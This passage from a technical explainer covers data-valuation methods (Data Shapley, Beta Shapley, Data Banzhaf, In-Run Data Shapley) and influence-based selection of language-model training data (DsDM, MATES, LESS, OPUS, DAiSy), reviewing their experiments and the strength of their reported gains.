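For individual examples, Ghorbani and Zou proposed an algorithm called truncated Monte Carlo, which samples random orders instead of going through every subset:

1. Put the training examples in random order.
2. Measure the utility with no training data.
3. Add the first example, train a model on it, and measure the utility again. Credit the example with the change.
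4. Add the next example, train a new model on everything added so far, and credit the newcomer with the change. Continue down the line.
5. When the utility comes within a small tolerance of U(D), stop training and give every remaining example a credit of zero for this order.
6. Repeat with new random orders until each example's average credit settles.

Truncation, the fifth step, works because one more example usually makes little difference to a model already trained on plenty of data. Ghorbani and Zou set the tolerance by resampling the test set to see how much a single model's measured performance varies, since smaller changes are hard to distinguish from noise.

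Without truncation, each order requires one training run per example, so a dataset of 1,000 examples and 1,000 random orders would take a million runs. If the algorithm stops a quarter of the way through each order, it needs a quarter of the runs and skips the longest ones. The runs for a full order use 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500 examples in total, and those for the first quarter use 31,375. If training time is proportional to the size of the dataset, stopping there saves about 94% of it.

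Ghorbani and Zou could compare their estimates with exact Shapley values only on synthetic datasets of 4 to 14 points, where the correlation was between 0.984 and 0.995. On datasets of 100 and 1,000 points, they tested truncation by stopping a quarter of the way through each random ordering of the training points. The resulting values had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the values from full orderings.

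A million training runs may be feasible when each takes a fraction of a second. If each run trained a language model for a day on one GPU, a million runs would take about 2,700 years on that GPU, or about 170 years if truncation saved 94% of the computation.

The same paper contains a faster method, Gradient Shapley. This method also shuffles the examples, but it trains only one model per order. It takes one gradient step on each example in turn and credits the example with the change in performance after that step. A thousand orders need a thousand short training runs instead of a million. On synthetic data, its values had a correlation of 0.9 or more with those from truncated Monte Carlo for logistic regression, and 0.7 to 0.88 for a small neural network. The correlation was only about 0.6 on two of the image datasets with mislabelled examples. In-Run Data Shapley, developed for language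 models several years later, also credits examples step by step.

### What the original experiments covered

The 2019 experiments used small datasets and mostly simple models. For their comparison on mislabelled data, Ghorbani and Zou used 3,000 emails, 600 of them with the wrong spam label, and two sets of 1,000 images with 100 wrong labels each. Their models were a naive Bayes classifier, a logistic regression and a neural network with one convolutional layer. When they used larger image networks, they froze every layer except the last.

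One experiment used 1,155 pictures of seven kinds of skin lesion, collected with an image search engine as a cheap substitute for expert photographs. The pictures' values were based on how well a model trained on them classified clinical images. Dropping the pictures with negative values and weighting the rest in proportion to their values raised accuracy on other clinical images from 29.6% to 37.8%.

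In another experiment, the players were 22 British health centres that had supplied patient records. The Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. Age was the strongest predictor across all patients, but Nottingham's diagnosed and healthy patients did not differ significantly in age. Ghorbani and Zou suggest that such unusual data explains the negative value.

They also checked whether the centres' values depended on the model, by valuing the centres with logistic regression, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier for ten kinds of cancer. The average rank correlation between two models' values ranged from 0.32 to 0.52, so a ranking computed with one kind of model only roughly predicts the ranking for another. The common shortcut of valuing data with a small, fast model and applying the results to a larger one is therefore less reliable. Even with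 the right model, the highest-valued examples do not necessarily work well together, as Wang, Yang and colleagues later showed.

### Beta Shapley and Data Banzhaf

Kwon and Zou (2021), in *Beta Shapley*, argued that machine learning does not need the efficiency axiom. Multiplying every value by ten breaks efficiency but leaves the ranking unchanged, and many applications use only the ranking. Values that satisfy the other three axioms are called semivalues. Each semivalue is a weighted average of marginal contributions, with each subset's weight depending only on its size. The leave-one-out value is a semivalue with all its weight on the largest subset, while the Shapley value gives each subset size the same total weight.

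Beta Shapley deals with the noise in marginal contributions to large subsets. As a subset grows, the effect of adding one more example shrinks towards zero faster than the random variation does. Kwon and Zou mislabelled 10% of the points in several 200-point datasets. The correctly labelled points clearly added more than the mislabelled ones in small subsets, but the two groups were indistinguishable in subsets of more than about 150 points. The Shapley value gives the noisy measurements from large subsets as much weight as the informative ones from small subsets.

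Beta Shapley has two parameters that adjust how much weight subsets of each size get. Beta(1,1) is the ordinary Shapley value, and Beta(16,1) favours small subsets. In a 200-point dataset, Beta(16,1) puts about 7.4% of its weight on the empty subset, while the Shapley value puts 0.5% there.

Kwon and Zou tested these values on 15 datasets with logistic regression. They measured how well each one detected mislabelled points using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of mislabelled points found with the share of flagged points that are mislabelled. Beta(16,1) averaged 0.458, Data Shapley 0.411 and the leave-one-out value 0.178.

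Models trained on a quarter of the data, chosen with probabilities based on the values, averaged 75.7% accuracy with Beta(16,1) and 74.9% with Data Shapley, which uses the ordinary Shapley value. Models trained on a randomly selected quarter averaged 72.2%. Beta(16,1) gave a modest improvement over random selection, and Data Shapley achieved about three quarters of that improvement.

*Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) addresses a different source of noise, the randomness of training. Neural networks start from random parameters and process their training data in random order, so two models trained on the same subset perform differently. Wang and Jia valued 20 images from the CIFAR-10 image dataset five times, changing only the random seed. The resulting rankings were essentially random, with an average rank correlation between runs of 0.001 for the leave-one-out value and 0.038 for the Shapley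 value.

The Banzhaf value, which John Banzhaf introduced in the 1960s to measure voting power, is the average of an example's marginal contributions to every subset of the other examples. Its rank correlation in the same experiment was 0.856. In the glove game, the left-glove owner completes a pair in three of the four groups the other owners can form (counting the empty group) and gets 75 cents, while each right-glove owner does so in one of four and gets 25 cents. These shares add up to $1.25 for a pair that sells for $1, which breaks the efficiency axiom. The Banzhaf value gives each of the two copies 0.15, the same as the Shapley value.

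Wang and Jia explain the stability with a quantity they call the safety margin. Suppose the true utilities favour one example over another by at least τ, on average, at every subset size. The safety margin is the smallest total error in the measured utilities that could reverse the order of two such examples. For 20 examples, their formulas give a margin of τ for the leave-one-out value, about 13τ for the Shapley value and 512τ for the Banzhaf value.

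A set of 20 examples has about a million subsets, and the total error is the square root of the sum of the squared errors across all of them. The Banzhaf margin therefore allows a typical error of half of τ per subset, while the Shapley margin allows about one hundredth of τ. The Shapley value is more fragile because it puts so much weight on the few very small and very large subsets that errors in those alone can change the ranking. Both margins are for the worst possible pattern of errors, so ordinary training noise may affect the ranking less.

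Equal weights also reduce the computation needed to estimate the Banzhaf value. One trains models on random subsets that include each example with probability one half. The estimate for z is the average utility of the subsets that contain z minus the average utility of those that do not, so every model contributes to every example's estimate. Wang and Jia proved that no other semivalue allows this reuse. A datamodel fitted to the same random subsets, without any penalty on its weights, estimates the same quantity, which is why the datamodel weights for the two copies were also 0.15.

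Data Banzhaf's more stable rankings did not always identify bad data better. Across 13 datasets, training with Banzhaf weights gave the best or joint-best accuracy on 11. For finding mislabelled points, Data Banzhaf had the highest F1 on only 6, and on a fraud-detection dataset it scored 0.47 against Data Shapley's 0.65.

Both semivalues, like most later attempts to speed up the Shapley value, still require training many models on subsets of the data. Yang and colleagues use the fact that in some models only a few training examples can affect a given prediction. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, uses only the most similar examples, so their method skips subsets that differ only in distant ones. They tested it on nearest-neighbour models, support vector machines, decision trees and graph neural networks. In a language model, every training document changes parameters that all predictions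 share, so no such small group exists.

In *Fast-DataShapley*, Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2025) train a network to predict the Shapley values of the training data for any new test example. The network doesn't need retraining for each test example, but preparing it requires training many models on subsets of the data, and they tested it only on image datasets.

### In-Run Data Shapley

Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, avoid retraining by changing the game. In their method, In-Run Data Shapley, every step of a training run is a separate game, and the players are the examples in that step's batch. The utility of a subset S is the change in the loss on a validation example if the step had used only the gradients of the examples in S:

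Uₜ(S) = ℓ(wₜ − η Σ ∇ℓ(wₜ, z), val) − ℓ(wₜ, val)

Here wₜ denotes the parameters before step t, η is the learning rate, ℓ is the loss, val is the validation example, and the sum runs over the examples z in S. Because wₜ comes from the actual training run, the game requires no other runs. But a batch of 16 examples has 65,536 subsets, and trying them all at every step would be far too slow.

The method therefore approximates the utility with a Taylor expansion, which replaces a complicated function near a point with a simpler one. One training step moves the parameters only slightly, so the validation loss changes almost in a straight line. The change is then approximately the dot product of the validation gradient with the movement of the parameters:

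Uₜ(S) ≈ −η Σ ∇ℓ(wₜ, val)·∇ℓ(wₜ, z)

This is a simple sum with one term per example. Adding z changes it by the same amount whichever other examples are in S, so the average over all subsets is just that amount:

φₜ(z) = −η ∇ℓ(wₜ, val)·∇ℓ(wₜ, z)

An example gets zero for any training step whose batch does not include it. Its value for the whole run is the sum of its values for each step, by the linearity axiom.

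Take a batch of two examples in a model with two parameters. The validation gradient is (1, 0), the training gradients are (2, 1) and (−1, 3), and η is 0.1. The scores are

- −0.1 × (1×2 + 0×1) = −0.2
- −0.1 × (1×(−1) + 0×3) = +0.1

Training on the first example lowers the validation loss by about 0.2, and training on the other raises it by about 0.1. The scores add up to −0.1, the predicted change in loss from the whole step, as efficiency requires. Negative scores are good here because the utility is a change in loss. Wang, Mittal and colleagues reverse the sign when they describe their experiments, so negative values there mean harmful data.

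Apart from the sign, this first-order score is identical to TracIn-Ideal, the full TracIn sum over every training step. Game theory gives the score a new justification. The leave-one-out and Banzhaf values for the same one-step game would also be identical, because all semivalues agree when an example adds the same amount to every subset. The first-order score therefore loses the Shapley value's main advantage, its treatment of overlapping examples, so if a batch contains two copies of a document, each gets full credit.

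A second-order version restores some of the overlap by including the curvature of the validation loss. It adds this term to each example's score:

(η²/2) ∇ℓ(wₜ, z)ᵀ H Σ ∇ℓ(wₜ, zⱼ)

H is the Hessian of the validation loss, and the sum runs over the whole batch. If H is the identity matrix in the example above, the batch gradients add up to (1, 4), and the extra terms are 0.03 and 0.055. The scores become −0.17 and +0.155. Their total of −0.015 is much closer to zero than the first-order prediction of −0.1, because the step overshoots along the second parameter. When several similar examples share a batch and the loss curves upward along their common gradient, the extra term reduces the credit each one gets.

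### How it avoids a separate gradient for each example

The formula needs the dot product of the validation gradient with each training example's gradient. Ordinary training runs one backward pass, the computation that produces gradients, for the whole batch and gets only the sum of the examples' gradients. Computing them separately would take 16 passes for a batch of 16.

Wang, Mittal and colleagues avoid this with what they call the ghost dot-product. Like K-FAC and LoGra, it uses the fact that a layer's gradient is the outer product of an input vector a and an output-gradient vector b. The dot product of two such gradients simplifies to

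(a₁·a₂) × (b₁·b₂)

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the program multiplies two dot products of length 1,000 instead of computing one between gradients with a million entries each. For text, it sums this product over every pair of tokens, one from each example.

An ordinary backward pass already computes a and b for every example in the batch. The program therefore adds the validation example to the batch, runs one backward pass, and uses the a and b values to calculate all the dot products. It leaves the validation example's gradient out of the update, so the model does not train on it. The second-order version needs one more backward pass.

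They measured the speed by training GPT2-Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on one A100 GPU:

| Method | Training examples per second |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.2 |
| First-order scores, ghost method | 70.5 |
| Second-order scores, ghost method | 34.4 |
| First-order scores, one gradient per example | 4.2 |
| Second-order scores, one gradient per example | 1.8 |

First-order scoring slows training by about 7%, and second-order scoring cuts training speed by more than half. The paper reports a speedup of more than 30-fold over computing separate gradients, but these figures give 17-fold for first-order scores and 19-fold for second-order scores.

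### What the scores showed about the Pile

Wang, Mittal and colleagues checked the approximation against a sampling estimate of the one-step Shapley value, using 1,000 random orders of a batch of 16. The rank correlation was 0.99 at a learning rate of 0.0006 and 0.79 at 0.005, which is well above the usual rates for pretraining. An earlier version of the paper (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) reported relative errors below 10% for the first-order approximation and below 4% for the second-order one, but in the final paper the second-order term made no notable difference to the accuracy of the predicted loss changes. These tests show that the formula solves the one-step game well, but not whether that game matches the effect of removing data from a whole run.

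The main experiment used the Pile, a large public collection of text that its creators had already filtered. Wang, Mittal and colleagues trained GPT2-Small for 20,000 steps on a random part of it and scored all 320,000 text sequences used in training against the Pile's own validation set. About 16% had negative second-order values. Some were plainly junk, such as sequences from a medical archive that contained only blank space, long strings of meaningless digits, and symbols left over from faulty web crawling. Others looked like normal text, and the paper attributes their negative values to differences between that text and the validation set.

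They then removed the sequences with negative values and trained a new model on the rest for 10,000 steps. It reached a test loss of 3.75 in about 25% fewer steps than the original run. Filtering with influence functions also sped up training, but slightly less. Results for a model with 410 million parameters were similar.

The 25% figure does not include the computing time used for scoring. The scoring run was twice as long as the run that benefited, so the method saves computing time overall only if developers reuse the filtered data several times. The experiment also did not compare the scores with simple rules that delete blank pages and strings of digits, which might have removed much of the same junk with almost no computation.

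Because the method scores every step, it can also show how a document's usefulness changes during training. For a validation text about mathematics, general web pages had positive value for the first few steps, then negative value, and finally almost none. Wang, Mittal and colleagues suggest that general text helps early on because it teaches basic grammar and common knowledge. Papers from arXiv contributed much more than their share of the Pile would suggest.

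In another test, Wang, Mittal and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rewrite training documents with increasing freedom and used the results as validation texts. They checked where the original document ranked among the 320,000 sequences. For a heavily reworded version, the original ranked about 32nd on average with In-Run Data Shapley, 39th with influence functions and second with BM25. For a new text on a similar topic, it ranked about 142nd with second-order In-Run Data Shapley, 292nd with influence functions and below 20,000th with BM25. The gradient methods could thus link texts that shared few words, although the averages come from only three original documents. The researchers take this as a reason to pay data owners even when a model's output does not resemble their work.

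### The limits of scoring a single run

In-Run Data Shapley scores training data using the actual training run. Like TracIn, it counts only a document's immediate effect at each step, although removing the document would also have slightly changed every later step. Wang, Mittal and colleagues describe their total utility as the cumulative change in loss if only part of the data had been used, but each step in that total starts from parameters reached by training on the full dataset.

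The second-order correction applies only to examples in the same batch, and in a large corpus the two copies of the document will almost never share one. If the model learns the document from the first copy, the later copy has a small gradient and gets little credit. The first copy may then get nearly all of the 0.3 because it came first, while a retraining-based Shapley value would give 0.15 to each.

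Scoring data for a single training run is an advantage for some purposes. Someone investigating why a particular deployed model behaves as it does wants the history of that model rather than an average over hypothetical models. Fixing the run also removes the noise that Data Banzhaf was designed to withstand, though a run with a different random seed could still produce a different ranking. Wang, Mittal and colleagues write that judging data quality calls for a score that does not depend on the random seed, but their Pile experiment uses scores from a single run to decide which data to remove.

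The method also needs the validation set before training begins, because it computes the scores during training. A developer who later wants to know which data affected a new task would have to train again or estimate the scores from saved checkpoints. Those estimates depend on which checkpoints the developer saved, and there is no established way to choose them.

Finally, the formula assumes plain gradient descent, while developers usually train language models with Adam. Adam rescales the step for each parameter and carries over momentum from earlier steps, so an example's gradient no longer gives the direction in which the example moves the parameters. Wang, Mittal and colleagues trained their models with a version of Adam but used the formula for plain gradient descent as an approximation. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) derives a first-order formula for Adam, which replaces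 the training example's gradient with the example's update direction.

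## Evidence that valuation scores can improve language model training

Wang, Mittal and colleagues used In-Run Data Shapley to find and remove text in the Pile that harmed training, and a small model then trained faster. Other groups have used similar scores, instead of the usual filters for web text, to choose most or all of a model's training data.

They point out that most of those filters select documents by how they look. A developer might keep pages that resemble Wikipedia, or discard any document with fewer than five sentences. Such rules reflect people's ideas about good writing, but clean text is useful only if it helps produce a model that performs well. A clumsy page that contains something new to the model may help more than a polished page that repeats what the model has already learned. They therefore argue that a document should be judged by its effect on the model, which depends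 on the model, the task and the stage of training.

### Choosing data by its predicted effect

*DSDM* (Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry, 2024) treats data selection as an optimization problem, which is to find the k training examples that give the lowest loss on a target set. It predicts the loss on each target example with a linear datamodel, which gives every candidate a weight, and then averages each candidate's weights over all the target examples. The predicted loss on the whole target set is the sum of the selected candidates' averaged weights, so the best choice is the k candidates with the lowest averages. This top-k selection is the exact solution if the datamodel is accurate, but the datamodel assumes that each example has the same effect whichever other examples are present.

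To avoid training on many random subsets, Engstrom and colleagues estimated the weights with TRAK, using gradients from four 125-million-parameter models. Their candidate pool was the English part of C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, which they split into about 217 million sequences of 1,024 tokens.

The DsDM experiments began with four separate target tasks. LAMBADA involves predicting the last word of a passage, SQuAD consists of questions about Wikipedia excerpts, Jeopardy of quiz-show trivia, and CS-Algorithms of small computer science problems. The experiments used one part of each task to choose the training data and a separate part for testing. On all four tasks, a 125-million-parameter model trained on 6 billion tokens selected by DsDM did about as well as a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on random data with ten times the compute.

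The DsDM paper also tests two methods that look for text similar to the target text. One trains a small classifier to tell target text from web text and keeps the pages that look most like the target. The developers of GPT-3 and PaLM used a similar classifier to find pages resembling high-quality sources. The other method, DSIR, chooses pages so that their mix of short word sequences matches the target's. Both methods matched DsDM on LAMBADA, but they did no better than random selection on SQuAD and CS-Algorithms.

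The selected texts help explain the difference. For SQuAD, the similarity methods chose encyclopedic passages on topics such as the Greek Bible and the Soviet wartime government. DsDM chose an advertisement for leather sofas with a question about which style the reader wants, and a dictionary entry for "adventurer" that ends in repeated nonsense. These texts look worse, but they contain questions or definitions, and the models trained on DsDM's selection answered SQuAD's questions better. The sequences that DsDM ranked lowest for SQuAD also included question-and-answer text, and training on them gave worse results than training on random data. Engstrom and colleagues compare these sequences to mislabelled examples, which look relevant but train a model to give wrong answers.

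A developer of a general model does not know every task in advance. Engstrom and colleagues therefore selected training data using an equal mix of LAMBADA, SQuAD and Jeopardy as the target set, and measured accuracy on 15 benchmarks. They trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on the selected data. The largest did as well as a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on random data with twice the compute. They call this a compute multiplier of 2.

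Averaging the 15 accuracies they report shows how much this means in practice:

| Training data | Parameters | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DsDM | 1.3 billion | 38.3% |
| Random | 1.3 billion | 36.3% |
| Random, with twice the compute | 1.8 billion | 38.3% |
| SemDeDup (removes near-duplicates) | 1.3 billion | 36.4% |
| Classifier | 1.3 billion | 35.6% |
| DSIR | 1.3 billion | 35.2% |

The compute multiplier of 2 thus corresponds to two percentage points of accuracy, because accuracy rises slowly with compute at this scale. The two points are an average, and results varied by task. On questions about news articles, DsDM scored 15.6%, compared with 7.5% for random data and 9.5% for the larger model. On HellaSwag, which asks how a described scene continues, DsDM scored 42.3%, below random selection at the same size (44.9%) and the larger model (50.1%).

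Here the classifier and DSIR used their original kind of target, a mix of Wikipedia, books and popular web pages. Engstrom and colleagues also gave them DsDM's three target tasks, and they still did not beat random selection. This suggests that the scoring method mattered as well as the target.

The choice of target task also mattered a lot. In 760-million-parameter models, choosing data for SQuAD alone mainly improved reading comprehension, and choosing it for Jeopardy alone mainly improved world knowledge. Choosing data for LAMBADA alone made the model worse at world-knowledge questions than random selection. Choosing data for all three tasks together gave the best overall result.

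### Updating the scores during pretraining

DsDM scores each document once, before training starts. Yu, Das and Xiong (2024) argue in *MATES* that a single score goes out of date as the model learns. In their experiments, a Wikipedia passage about a college football game ranked near the top of 80,000 documents at step 20,000 of pretraining and fell to about 23,000th by step 30,000. Simple narratives ranked highest early in training, followed later by specialized material such as a guide to forklift training.

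MATES tracks these changes with a small model that predicts influence. The procedure is:

1. Pretrain the language model on random data for 10,000 steps.
2. Take a sample of documents from outside the training pool. For each one, run a single training step on that document alone, starting from the current model, and record how much the loss on a reference task falls.
3. Train BERT-base, a small model that reads text but does not generate it, to predict this number from the document's text.
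4. Use BERT to score the whole pool, and draw 20% of it at random, giving documents with higher scores a better chance.
5. Pretrain on the chosen data for another 10,000 steps, then return to step 2.

The second step measures an example's immediate effect on the current model, which TracIn estimates with gradients. Measuring this for every document would be slow, since each measurement takes about 2.5 seconds on one GPU for a model of 1 billion parameters. Instead, BERT learns to score millions of other documents from only 160,000 measurements over the whole run.

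Yu and colleagues pretrained models of 410 million and 1 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens from C4, with LAMBADA as the reference task. Their selection method raised average accuracy on nine other tasks from 44.5% with random selection to 45.8% for the smaller model, and from 46.4% to 47.5% for the larger one. DSIR did slightly worse than random selection at both sizes. DsDM gained only 0.4 and 0.3 points, much less than in its own paper, though here its target set was LAMBADA alone. SemDeDup, which uses no influence scores, gained 0.7 points at both sizes.

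The gains are small enough that test noise matters. The results table gives each average a standard error (the uncertainty due to the limited number of test questions) of 1.3 or 1.4 points, as large as the gain from MATES. But these figures seem to be the mean of the nine tasks' separate errors. If those errors are independent, the standard error of each nine-task average is about 0.45 points, and the smaller model's 1.3-point gain is about twice the standard error of the difference. This calculation ignores variation between training runs, which would need repeated runs to measure.

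MATES needed 13% more total compute than random selection to train the larger model on the same number of tokens. But it reached the accuracy of the full random run with 43% of that run's compute, including the compute used for selection. It helped least on two tasks where the smaller model scored close to chance, and on one of these, a set of hard science questions, it scored slightly below random selection.

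When Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on a single checkpoint and then stopped updating it, the correlation between its predictions and the measured influence stayed below 0.5, while the correlation for the updated predictor reached about 0.7 by step 40,000. The predictors that were not updated also chose data that led to lower accuracy.

For source code, the prediction step has worked less well. In *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection*, Xing, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens from StarCoderData, an open collection of programs. They also measured influence with single training steps, using the loss on solutions to programming problems as the reference. Checking whether generated programs run correctly would have been more direct, but scoring a corpus that way could mean running billions of programs.

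Continuing to train on files with high measured influence improved the model on practical tests, such as the share of problems it solved. Files that were useful for one programming task were often not useful for another, and the set of useful files changed during training before stabilizing in the later stages. Two common filters, one based on how predictable the text is to a model and the other on a language model's quality ratings, chose very different files.

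However, when Xing and colleagues trained small models to predict influence, the predictions were poor and led to the selection of worse data. They conclude that this approach is not yet practical for large-scale pretraining. Their results support the principle behind MATES but cast doubt on its use of small models to predict influence, which it needs because a developer can measure influence directly for only a small sample of a large corpus.

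### Scoring documents as a set

DsDM and MATES both add up individual scores, which ignores interactions between documents. Group-MATES, a 2025 successor to MATES, tries to estimate how much a document adds to those already selected. It measures influence along sampled stretches of training, so each document's effect reflects the documents before it. It then trains a predictor that combines a document's individual influence with weights for its relationships to the other documents in the set.

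Comparing every pair of documents in a large pool would take too long, so Group-MATES divides the pool into clusters of related documents and selects documents separately within each cluster.

Group-MATES's developers tested it on DataComp-LM, a benchmark that fixes the training recipe so that researchers can compare ways of choosing data. With models of about 400 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, Group-MATES improved average performance on 22 tasks by a relative 3.5% to 9.4% compared with random selection. A score of 40%, for example, would rise to between 41.4% and 43.8%. The improvement was nearly twice that of methods that score documents one at a time. Group-MATES also reduced the number of tokens needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of up to 1.75.

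### Choosing data for fine-tuning

Gradient scores are easier to use in fine-tuning because the pool of data is far smaller and the developer usually knows what the model is for. LESS (Xia et al., 2024) uses a few examples of the desired task to search a collection of instructions and answers for training data that would help with it.

LESS first fine-tunes the model briefly with LoRA and saves checkpoints. At each checkpoint, it stores compressed gradients for the LoRA matrices. It scores each example by the cosine similarity between the example's gradient and the gradient of the target examples, combined across checkpoints.

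Xia and colleagues used a pool of about 270,000 instruction examples and models with 7 billion to 13 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on the 5% of examples that LESS chose often gave better results than fine-tuning on the whole pool. Data chosen with a smaller model also worked for larger models and for models from other families, so a developer can score the data with the smaller model.

LESS did not transfer well to pretraining. When Yu and colleagues tested it with their 410-million-parameter model, average accuracy was 44.6%, against 44.5% for random selection. LESS used about 39 times as much compute, mostly to calculate a gradient for every candidate document. The result does not count against LESS for fine-tuning, where the pool of candidate data is thousands of times smaller, but it shows why pretraining needs scores that take less compute.

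### Selecting data at every training step

Two methods from 2026 choose data at every step of pretraining. One of them, *OPUS* (Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), uses the current model to score a buffer of candidate sequences, then trains on half of them and discards the rest.

Their main objection to earlier methods concerns the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Like In-Run Data Shapley, most earlier scores assume plain gradient descent rather than Adam or the newer Muon. Wang, Ouyang and colleagues therefore score the gradient as the optimizer reshapes it. For a candidate z, the score is

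η u(z)·g − η² u(z)·G

Here η is the learning rate, u(z) is the reshaped gradient of z, g is the gradient of the target set, and G is the sum of the reshaped gradients of the sequences already chosen for this step. The first term is high if training on z would lower the loss on the target set. The second term lowers the score of a sequence that pushes the parameters in the same direction as those already chosen. This term accounts for overlap within a step, as the second-order version of In-Run Data Shapley does, but it replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix.

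To reduce computation, OPUS scores only the first 512 tokens of each sequence and compresses the gradients to 8,192 numbers. It then samples sequences at random, with higher-scoring sequences more likely to be chosen. The target set is 30 million tokens of the web text most similar to the questions in the test benchmarks.

Wang, Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) on 30 billion tokens chosen from a pool of 3 trillion. The pool came from FineWeb, a filtered collection of web pages. The table gives average accuracy on ten benchmarks, in percent:

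| Model and optimizer | Random, 30 billion tokens | OPUS, 30 billion tokens | Random, 60 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, Adam | 39.3 | 41.4 | 39.6 |
| GPT-2 Large, Muon | 39.7 | 40.3 | 40.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, Adam | 40.4 | 41.0 | 41.3 |
| GPT-2 XL, Muon | 40.3 | 41.8 | 41.3 |

OPUS beat random selection in all four settings, and in three it beat random selection given twice as many tokens. Its average was also higher than those of five fixed filters, though for GPT-2 Large with Muon the best filter came within 0.1 points. GREATS, an older method that scores raw gradients, did worse than random selection in three of the four settings, which supports taking the optimizer into account.

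The 1.5-point gain for GPT-2 XL with Muon is much weaker evidence than it looks, because most of it comes from one benchmark of ambiguous pronouns, where accuracy rose from 36.5% to 48.1%. Guessing would score about 50% on that benchmark, since each question has two possible answers. The average gain across the other nine benchmarks is only 0.3 points. The gain for GPT-2 Large with Adam is more convincing because it is spread over most of the benchmarks.

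The same pronoun benchmark accounts for most of the gap between two ways of picking sequences from the buffer. With GPT-2 XL, always taking the highest-scoring sequences gave 40.5%, against 41.8% for the random draw that favours high scores. Without the pronoun questions, the figures are 40.9% and 41.0%. For GPT-2 Large with Muon, OPUS beat random selection by 0.5 points with a buffer of 64 sequences, but the difference was less than 0.1 points with a buffer of 16 or 32.

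Other tests were more favourable to OPUS. Wang, Ouyang and colleagues trained the same models on FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that a classifier rates as most educational. OPUS could choose only from documents with the lowest passing rating, while the other methods used the higher-rated ones. GPT-2 XL trained with OPUS needed 17 billion tokens to reach the validation loss that random selection reached with 60 billion. On six benchmarks that were not used to build the target set, average accuracy was 40.1% with OPUS and 38.1% with random selection.

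They also continued the pretraining of Qwen3-8B, an already trained model with 8 billion parameters, on a collection of science text. The model did better on two science benchmarks after training on 0.5 billion tokens chosen by OPUS than after training on all 3 billion tokens in the collection.

### Scoring candidates without running them through the model

OPUS runs every candidate through the language model and then discards half. *DAiSy* (Fan and Jaggi, 2026) avoids this waste by scoring only documents the model is already training on and using those scores to train a predictor for the rest.

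Before training, they convert each document in the pool into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding, that roughly represents its content. During training, they calculate the influence of the documents in the current batch with the ghost technique used by In-Run Data Shapley, which needs only one backward pass. A linear formula then learns to predict a document's influence from its embedding:

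predicted influence of x = w · embedding(x) + a constant

Every ten steps, the program refits the weights w to recent scores, counting older scores slightly less. A few documents with extreme scores could distort the fit, so the program ranks the scores and maps the ranks onto a bell curve. Scoring a new candidate takes a single dot product, so the program can score up to 64 times as many tokens as it trains on. Passing every candidate through the language model would take far too much computation.

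Fan and Jaggi trained models of 124 million and 720 million parameters on 33.6 billion tokens from FineWeb. In their main experiment, the target set contained training questions from five benchmarks, and they tested on unseen questions from these and three other benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy over all eight, in percent:

| Method | 124 million parameters | 720 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
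| Random selection | 43.2 | 49.0 |
| Embedding similarity, 64 times as many candidates | 46.4 | 51.8 |
| DAiSy, 4 times as many candidates | 45.2 | 52.4 |
| DAiSy, 64 times as many candidates | 48.5 | 54.1 |

These gains are much larger than those of MATES or OPUS. The similarity baseline, which keeps the documents whose embeddings are closest to the average of the target set, achieved more than half of the improvement at both sizes. With only four times as many candidates as documents kept, it was almost as good as DAiSy for the smaller model (45.1%), so the influence scores mattered most when the selection was strict.

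Strict selection made the models better at school-style questions but worse at predicting general text. The loss on ordinary FineWeb text rose by about 0.1 when DAiSy chose from four times as many candidates and by about 0.4 when it chose from 64 times as many. On LAMBADA, which was not in the target set, the larger model's accuracy fell from 42.9% with random selection to 37.6%.

To test whether the method needs benchmark questions, Fan and Jaggi replaced the target set with 721 documents that had high educational ratings. With the larger model and the widest choice of candidates, DAiSy reached 53.1%, against 49.0% for random selection from FineWeb. Random selection from FineWeb-Edu, which a quality classifier had already filtered, reached 52.2%, so DAiSy beat the filter alone by about one percentage point. With a target set of ordinary web pages spread evenly across topics, DAiSy did no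 better than random selection in any setting.

In a test on six languages, choosing data with a balanced set of benchmark questions as the target made Chinese about 80% of the training text. In the middle setting, which considered 16 times as many candidates, losses on the other five languages rose sharply, and average performance was about the same as with random selection. Using high-quality text from all six languages as the target gave better results and a more balanced mix.

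Fan and Jaggi also found that when they cut the pool to 10 billion tokens, a predictor with a long memory kept selecting the same relevant documents, and the model overfitted to them. Shortening the memory made the predictor switch to other documents sooner, and penalizing documents whose gradients matched the direction of recent updates improved the results further.

Some of DAiSy's benchmark gains lasted through instruction tuning, which turns a model into an assistant. Fan and Jaggi took the larger models they had trained with DAiSy and the educational target set, and tuned them on instructions for up to five epochs. On questions in chat format, these models stayed 2.0 to 4.8 points ahead of the model trained on random data. The lead was less consistent on plain questions and almost disappeared with the narrowest choice of candidates.

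### Model size, target sets and scoring costs

These experiments are small compared with commercial training runs. Group-MATES trained models of up to 3 billion parameters, and the other pretraining studies stopped at about 1.5 billion, except for the science training of Qwen3-8B, which started from an already trained model. Most runs used 25 to 34 billion tokens, while developers of large models use trillions. Yu and colleagues expect MATES to benefit from larger runs because scoring would take up a smaller share of the total computation and there would be more data to choose from, but they also warn of new stability problems.

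The few comparisons across model sizes do not establish whether the benefit of valuation scores depends on model size. DAiSy matched random selection on the target benchmarks with 7.6 times fewer tokens for its smaller model and 4.7 times fewer for its larger one, but its gains in accuracy were about the same at both sizes. Fan and Jaggi trained each model only once, and most of the other studies also report single runs.

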